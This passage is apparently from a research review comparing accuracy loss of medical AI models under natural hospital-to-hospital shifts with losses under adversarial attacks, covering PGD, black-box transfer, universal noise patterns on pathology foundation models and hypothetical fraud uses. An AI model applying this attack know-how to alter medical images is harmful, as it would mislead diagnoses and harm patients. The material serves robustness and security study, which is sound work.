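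Azizmalayeri and colleagues also measured how unusual each patient was, using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records. It reconstructs the records of unfamiliar kinds of patient less accurately, so a larger reconstruction error indicates a patient less like those in the development data. Predictions were worse for unfamiliar patients at every hospital. At one, the prediction error rose gradually and then jumped for the least familiar tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the four hospitals that supplied the development data could still use that model if it withheld predictions for such patients. The new hospital had many unfamiliar patients, so it would ideally adapt the model first.

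A hospital can run this check without the original patients' records, because the developer needs to share only the trained autoencoder. The matching still requires some information about the original population.

These results depend on how error is measured, however. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). When deaths are rare, this score tends to rise with the death rate even if the model is equally good. The two hospitals with the highest death rates, 3.8% and 3.9%, were among the three where matching closed the gap. Unfamiliar patients may also have been more likely to die. Some of the extra error may therefore reflect sicker patients rather than worse predictions.

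Matching also accounts only for what the hospital records. If one hospital's surgeons are more skilled, or its patients are frailer in ways that aren't recorded, the analysis will count the effect as a changed relation. And if the new hospital has hardly any patients like the original ones, there are too few to reweight.

Similarity between centres can help a hospital choose a model as well as explain a loss of accuracy. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more two centres differed, the worse a model from one was calibrated at the other, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

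Comparing average outcomes predicted calibration at least as well. Models from centres with similar average outcomes were better calibrated, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts the cancer will return in half of patients will overestimate the risk where it returns in a third. The comparison is still useful because a hospital often knows its own average outcome and can look up the average for each published model. The correlations also mean that one good external validation may show only that the two hospitals had similar average outcomes.

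### Which way the published evidence leans

Published results exaggerate losses in some ways. Dramatic failures attract attention, and WILDS, Wild-Time and TableShift deliberately picked tasks with clear drops. Many studies of simple risk models also use the score on the training patients as the baseline, so they count ordinary overfitting as part of the loss at the new site.

Other biases hide losses. Researchers have little reason to publish a new model that failed its external test, and Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many of the radiology models did well both internally and externally. Some shortcuts work at both the old and the new hospital, so an external test doesn't reveal them. Retrospective tests also often miss practical failures, such as Google's eye-screening system rejecting photographs.

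The biggest gap in the evidence is that many models have never been tested elsewhere. In Wessler and colleagues' review, 58% of 1,382 cardiovascular models had no external validation. Models from larger development studies were more likely to be validated, which is a reason to suspect that the untested models are somewhat less reliable than the tested ones.

Regulated commercial products often reach the market without a prospective trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They call these trials prospective, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective, which leaves 30 (2.2%). Three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly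 to patients, such as death or serious illness.

That count is probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and some trials may have had no link. They found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, whereas *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, which relied on descriptions of testing in the summaries, counted prospective tests for 33 of 717 devices (5%).

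A device without a prospective trial may still have been tested on stored data. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for clinical performance studies of any kind for 903 devices authorised by August 2024. They found one for 505 devices (56%) and none for 218, and the information was missing for the other 180. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. The differences were much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. Recalls are also weak evidence of accuracy at new sites, since many involved how people used the device.

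These biases do not fully cancel out. The reviews support a typical loss of 10% to 15% of the margin for models that someone chose to test and publish. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that independent tests on clearly different patients can find losses several times as large. No comparable figure exists for products that hospitals use without an outside test.

### Whether tuning for accuracy makes a model fragile

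A theory from physics and engineering suggests that the best-performing models should be the most fragile. Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who introduced the theory in 1999 and called it highly optimized tolerance, argued that designing a system to cope very well with expected disturbances can leave it extremely sensitive to unexpected ones. In one of their examples, sparks land more often in some parts of a forest than in others. A forester who puts firebreaks mainly where sparks are common can grow more trees and lose few of them. But if sparks start landing elsewhere, they reach dense forest with few breaks and cause enormous fires.

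Carlson and Doyle's theory covers designed and evolved systems in general. Applied to predictive models, it implies that a model tuned more closely to its original data should lose more accuracy when the data change. In a weak version of this prediction, the model that was more accurate on the original data loses more but is still more accurate at the new site. In a strong version, it loses so much that it becomes the less accurate of the two.

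Most evidence from image recognition contradicts the strong version. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image models on familiar and shifted data, including the wildlife and land-use tasks from WILDS. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, and the relationship was often close to a straight line after a standard rescaling of the scores. The relationship held across different network designs, training settings and amounts of training data.

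In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, but the models that were more accurate on the old ones tended to lose less.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship on the tumour slides from WILDS, where Koh and colleagues' results at the fifth hospital had varied so much between training runs. For a 2022 paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues trained many models on the same slides and encouraged them to rely on different features. Some models with higher accuracy at the original hospitals did worse at the new one.

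This can happen when some features are useful everywhere and others only at the sites where the model was trained. Suppose a model that uses only the shape of cells is right 90% of the time at its training hospitals and 88% at a new one. Adding the tint of the stain raises its accuracy to 93% at the training hospitals, where tint happens to correlate with cancer, but lowers it to 75% at the new one. Once a model has learned the features that work everywhere, it may be able to improve further at its training sites only by using the others. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared models that had all learned similar features.

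*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) showed that label errors combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the usual relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data have lower accuracy on new data. To fit a mislabelled image, a model has to use details unrelated to the disease, and relying on those details causes errors elsewhere. More training data did not necessarily solve the problem. This is a concern for medical models because many of them learn from labels that software extracted from doctors' reports.

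Medical studies have found that a higher AUC at one site can come with either a higher or a lower AUC at another. Yang and colleagues found that the chest X-ray models with the best AUCs in Boston also tended to have the best AUCs at other hospitals. But when Zech and colleagues widened the difference in pneumonia rates between two training hospitals, the AUC rose at those hospitals and tended to fall in Indiana.

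High accuracy makes a model fragile only when it comes from unstable features. Developers cannot tell from the score at the original hospital whether it does. If they pick the model with the highest internal score, they will usually choose well, but where one of these features offers a strong shortcut, they may discard the model that would have worked best elsewhere. To find out, they need labelled cases from at least one hospital where the shortcut does not hold.

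## Loss in deployment compared with adversarial attack

When hospitals, machines and patients changed for ordinary reasons, the model in a typical published test lost a tenth to a seventh of its margin over chance. Deliberately altered inputs can do far more damage. With such inputs, researchers have reduced the AUCs of medical image models from above 0.85 to 0, meaning that every patient with the disease scored lower than every patient without it. Training models to resist attacks has done little to protect them from most natural shifts.

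### How an attack works

An attacker starts with an input such as a photograph and looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the result as the largest loss near each input, averaged over all inputs:

adversarial loss = average over cases of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

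Here x is the image, y is the correct answer and L measures the model's error. δ is the change to the image, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. For small colour photographs, researchers often set ε to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Finding the exact maximum is usually too slow. The standard approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), relies on the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the error. It works in four steps:

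1. Compute the gradient for the current image.
2. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.
3. Move any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.
4. Repeat, for instance 20 times.

A white-box attack requires full access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. Attackers then often compute the changes to the input on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the real one.

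Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score the most by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative weight, each by ε. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

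Suppose a logistic regression classifies images of 10,000 pixels, each pixel has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, so together they add 10, which can raise a predicted probability from below 1% to above 99%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1. The attacker's advantage grows with the size of the image, because four times as many pixels make the attack's effect four times as large but only double the effect of random noise.

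Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the full range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see the changes but can still read the digits easily.

The explanation fits deep networks less well because they are only partly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts a basic assumption of the theory. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes another explanation, in which networks rely on features that help predict the answer but that a tiny change can reverse.

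### Attacks on everyday photographs

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Their network was 95.2% accurate after ordinary training, but *Accuracy on the Line* notes that networks trained this way usually have little or no resistance to such attacks. The table shows results for the same design after adversarial training.

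| Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| Altered in 7 steps, using a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Altered in 7 steps, using a separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| Altered in 7 steps, using the network itself | 50.0% |
| Altered in 20 steps, using the network itself | 45.8% |

The network lost 54% of its margin over chance under the strongest attack, but hardly any when the attacker had only an ordinary network to work with. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about eight percentage points.

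Defences have improved since then. Researchers' own tests often overstated how well their defences worked, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking that tests every model with the same combination of attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 186 models in the ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate on unaltered photographs and 75.3% accurate under attack, with the same limit of 8 out of 255. It lost 22% of its margin, about as much as some of the pneumonia models lost at new hospitals.

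That result applies only to small photographs, ten categories and changes within the limit. Models do worse on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. The 30 ranked models there averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 46.7% under attack, even though the limit was half as large.

Bunzel also measured how much the defences reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. This comparison is approximate, because more than half of the models had no exact match. Even the most robust model was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

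### Attacks on medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on well-known medical systems. They attacked them with changes too small to see and with visible patches on the image. The table gives AUCs, with accuracy in brackets.

| Images | Retina (diabetic retinopathy) | Chest X-ray (collapsed lung) | Skin (melanoma) |
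|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.910 (91.0%) | 0.937 (94.9%) | 0.858 (87.6%) |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0.000 (0%) | 0.000 (0%) | 0.000 (0%) |
| Invisible changes, black-box | 0.002 (0.01%) | 0.014 (15.1%) | 0.071 (37.9%) |
| Computed patch, black-box | 0.000 (3.9%) | 0.004 (9.7%) | 0.000 (1.4%) |
| Patch made from a real image | 0.828 (78.5%) | 0.539 (92.1%) | 0.482 (67.5%) |

Even the black-box attacker had a large advantage, because the substitute was a separately trained network with the same design as the real one. A matching design may not be hard to find, since most medical image models start from one of a few public networks. The attacker also had to alter each digital image before it reached the model to make the invisible changes. A computed patch works on any image, so someone could stick it to a camera lens.

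Crude tampering can also work. The control patch, made from a real image, removed 91% of the X-ray model's margin and all of the skin model's, although the X-ray model's accuracy hardly changed.

All the attacks with computed changes removed more than twice the model's margin over chance, because they lowered its AUC from nearly perfect to near 0, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. By comparison, DeepDerm lost 84% of its margin on the Stanford skin photographs, and the Mount Sinai pneumonia model lost 28% on NIH X-rays. The models and test images differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

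Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) provide a closer comparison in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained models to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients in a public collection. They tested the models on slides from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany, and attacked the same slides. The vision transformer, a newer design than the ResNet, divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The attacks in the table are white-box, and the scores are AUCs.

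| Strength of attack | ResNet | ResNet, adversarial training | Vision transformer | Vision transformer, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| Low | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Medium | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| High | 0.429 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.906 |

The ResNet's AUC of 0.960 already includes any loss from moving to a new hospital. An AUC cannot be higher than 1, so that loss was at most 0.04. The strongest attack in the table lowered the same network's AUC by another 0.53 on the same patients. The attack did more damage on a harder task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer in patients from Bern. The ResNet's AUC on this task fell from 0.782 to 0.380 under the weakest attack and to 0.000 under the strongest.

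The strongest of these attacks was still more than 100 times weaker than the level at which a doctor could see the noise on the slides. The transformer's advantage mostly disappeared at a much higher attack strength, close to the limit of what people can see. A white-box attack then changed the transformer's answer on 61% of image tiles, compared with 64% for the ResNet. Black-box attacks, which are made without access to the model, were less effective. At the highest strength in the table, a black-box attack changed the ResNet's answer on 24% of tiles, compared with 50% for a white-box attack.

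The problem persists in foundation models. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one public model, UNI2-h, to compute a single noise pattern, which they added to every test image. They then measured how accurately simple classifiers built on three foundation models identified nine tissue types, where guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

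| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, used to compute the pattern | 97.4% | 12.3% | 99% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% | 83% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% | 56% |

This attacker needed no access to Virchow2 or Prov-GigaPath and did not have to compute a new change for each image. Virchow2 lost more accuracy than Prov-GigaPath, although Grisi and colleagues had found that Virchow2's embeddings were much less dominated by the hospital a slide came from. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model can evidently cope well with differences between hospitals and still be easy to attack.

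The damage was smaller in a system that answers questions about whole slides. When Wang and colleagues computed a noise pattern against that system's own image model, its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. The largest drop they highlight, from 79.3% to 60.6%, was in predicting whether a breast tumour had oestrogen receptors. Blurring the images largely neutralised the original pattern but also removed details that pathologists need. The researchers then computed a new pattern that worked despite the blurring.

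### New photographs that nobody altered

Researchers need new photographs of the same kinds of object to compare attacks with natural shifts on the same tasks. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provided these photographs in rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Model | Original test | New test | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
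| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, a widely used ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 7% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 13% |
| ImageNet, a widely used ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10, a good network loses between 3% and 7% of its margin on new photographs, while an attacker can remove nearly all of an ordinary network's margin.

Much of the ImageNet drop came from how people chose the pictures. Online workers selected the candidate images that they thought showed a given category, such as a breed of dog. Recht and colleagues designed the new test set in the table to match the original in how often workers selected each image. When they instead used only the images selected most often, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test.

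The matching also had a statistical bias, as *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found. As few as ten workers judged each image, so some difficult images got high selection rates by luck. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points lost on ImageNet unexplained. The rest of the loss arose because the new test set was harder than its makers intended.

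### Whether resisting attacks helps with natural shifts

Recht and colleagues also tested a standard adversarially trained model on the new CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy was almost exactly what they would have predicted for an ordinary model with the same original score, so the defence gave no extra protection. It may even have lowered accuracy on the new photographs, because adversarial training lowers the original score. By their formula, a model with 87.3% accuracy on the original photographs, as Mądry and colleagues' network had, would score about 75% on the new ones, whereas the widely used ResNet scored 89.7% on them.

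Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, looked at this question on a much larger scale, with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Some conditions used new, unaltered photographs, and others used images that researchers had blurred, covered in artificial snow or attacked. More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so the researchers used two measures to separate robustness from general accuracy:

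- **Effective robustness** is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the trend among ordinary models would predict from its original score.
- **Relative robustness** is the model's accuracy on the shifted data minus that of the same model without the defence.

A useful defence needs to reduce the drop in accuracy and also raise the accuracy that remains after it. A model that falls from 80% to 75% loses less than one that falls from 90% to 76%, but the second still gives users more correct answers.

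Resistance to attack was almost unrelated to effective robustness on the new ImageNet photographs, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation was a little higher, at 0.24, for resistance to artificial changes such as blur and snow.

Adversarial training helped in one respect on two collections of video frames. The test started with a frame and scored each model on the neighbouring frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on the two collections. But their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common network design, so the same networks made fewer mistakes without the defence. Some of the benefit may have carried over because the test, like an attack, uses the worst image close to a given one.

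The clearest exception was a dataset of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the trend on these images and 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without the defence. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the new ImageNet photographs, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best.

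Later studies disagree about adversarial training. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can make a model rely more on shortcuts. In a simple linear model where some features determine the answer and others are shortcuts, adversarial training increased reliance on the shortcuts when the attacker had a limited total amount of change to spread over the features. When each feature had its own limit, as in most of the image tests, this happened only if the shortcuts varied on a larger scale than the features that determine the answer.

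In a chest X-ray, for example, a small change to the image can hide a faint haze in the lungs but cannot remove a bright metal token from the corner. A model trained to ignore anything that such a change can alter might therefore rely more on the token, which would make it less accurate at a new hospital.

Other work is more favourable. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports the improvement stated in its title. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, presents adversarial training as a way to improve performance on shifted data. One of its examples is FreeLB, a version for language models that improved generalisation in most scenarios. The evidence therefore supports testing adversarial training on the particular shift a developer expects, but gives little reason to expect a general benefit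 at new sites.

### The worst case and the average

An attack measures the worst result near each input. Deployment measures the average result over inputs that nobody chose to cause errors:

deployment loss = average over new cases of L(x, y)

The same model can lose far more accuracy under adversarial attack than in deployment. Suppose a model reads every slide correctly but would misread one in a million slightly altered versions of each. A hospital whose scanner adds a little random noise would almost never see an error, but an attacker who could search for the misread versions would cause one on every slide.

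A natural shift can also be much larger than the limit set on an adversarial attack. A different stain, for example, may obviously change the colour of a whole slide. A model can therefore resist every change within that limit and still fail at a hospital that uses a different stain.

In the WILDS tumour task, the model's accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital. At those rates, it would make 680 errors on 10,000 slides from the training hospitals and 2,970 on the same number from the fifth.

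An attacker at one of the original hospitals would have to alter about 2,460 slides to cause the same number of extra errors, even if every attack succeeded. That count includes the 6.8% of slides that the model would have misread anyway, where an attack adds no error. If only half of the attacks worked, the attacker would need about 4,900 slides. The attacker also has to gain access to each image, while a change of hospital affects every slide without any deliberate action.

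However, the fifth hospital was a bad case. At the fourth, where accuracy was 84.9%, the model would make 830 extra errors, and an attacker could cause as many by altering about 890 slides. An error count also doesn't show who is harmed. An attacker can choose the patient and the wrong answer, and may need only a few images to profit. A few altered slides would also be much harder to notice than a rise in errors across a hospital.

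The same arithmetic shows when adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, then with Mądry and colleagues' figures it still makes fewer errors overall than an adversarially trained one unless attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. With the best model in Bunzel's review and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the break-even point is about 7%. This calculation weights every error equally, so a developer who fears a few very harmful attacks might accept the loss of accuracy even if attacks were much rarer. The loss can also be smaller on a particular task, as it was for Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' kidney slides.

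### How realistic small-change attacks are

Some security researchers doubt that attackers would bother with tiny, carefully computed changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a type of attack for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of it. They accept that researchers should consider future threats, but want them to prioritize real-world situations. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly argues that, for image models, it is unclear how the usual rules apply to systems in real use, and that attackers have other methods.

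Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities wrote a 2022 paper whose title says that real attackers don't compute gradients. They could not identify an attacker who had done so, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives some practical reasons why such attacks are difficult against software that detects break-ins to computer networks: outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, the system does not answer their queries, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely.

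But an attacker does not always need gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers attacked a detector in commercial use, using gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. The paper suggests that a real attacker could instead try random changes and keep the ones that worked.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine gives people strong motives to attack models. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in the United States in 2011. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer used a model to check from photographs whether each operation was needed, a dishonest doctor could add invisible noise to borderline images so that the model always approved the operation. A drug company could likewise alter scans to make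 tumours appear to shrink in a trial, and an insurer could alter retinal photographs to avoid paying for surgery.

A fraudster could more simply submit another patient's photograph, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare the photograph with the patient's earlier images or look for duplicates. An adversarial change would leave the identifying details intact. To defend against such changes, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that cameras and scanners store a digital fingerprint of every image when they take it, which would reveal later changes. This would not stop someone from putting a patch on the lens.

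These examples are concrete, as Gilmer and colleagues ask, but hypothetical. They assume that insurers or regulators trust a model's answer without an independent check, and that the attacker can alter images before the model receives them. The spread of public foundation models makes the alterations easier to compute. If many hospitals build on the same few models, an attacker can work on a public copy, as Wang and colleagues did.

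The established cases of people evading working systems are much cruder. Spammers have long misspelled words or added innocent ones to get past email filters, as Finlayson and colleagues note. They also suggest that some medical billing already resembles an adversarial attack, because hospitals look for combinations of diagnosis codes that bring higher payments. Both practices show that people change what they submit when an automated decision affects their income, and neither requires invisible changes or access to a model's gradients.

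Attacks may also be useful as a test even if nobody carries them out. If a tiny change reverses a diagnosis, the model must be relying on something a doctor would not look for, and the same weakness might cause errors at a new hospital. The explanation based on easily reversed features supports the first claim. The second is weaker, because a feature that an attacker can easily reverse can still be equally useful at every hospital. Conversely, stain colour differs between laboratories even though a small change cannot disguise it.

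Moayeri and colleagues found that shortcuts in the training data can make a model more resistant to attack, provided that the same shortcuts still work in the test data. A hospital that chose a model for its resistance to attacks could therefore end up with one that relies heavily on shortcuts. Taori and colleagues recommend testing robust models on natural shifts as well, while continuing to study attacks as a security problem.
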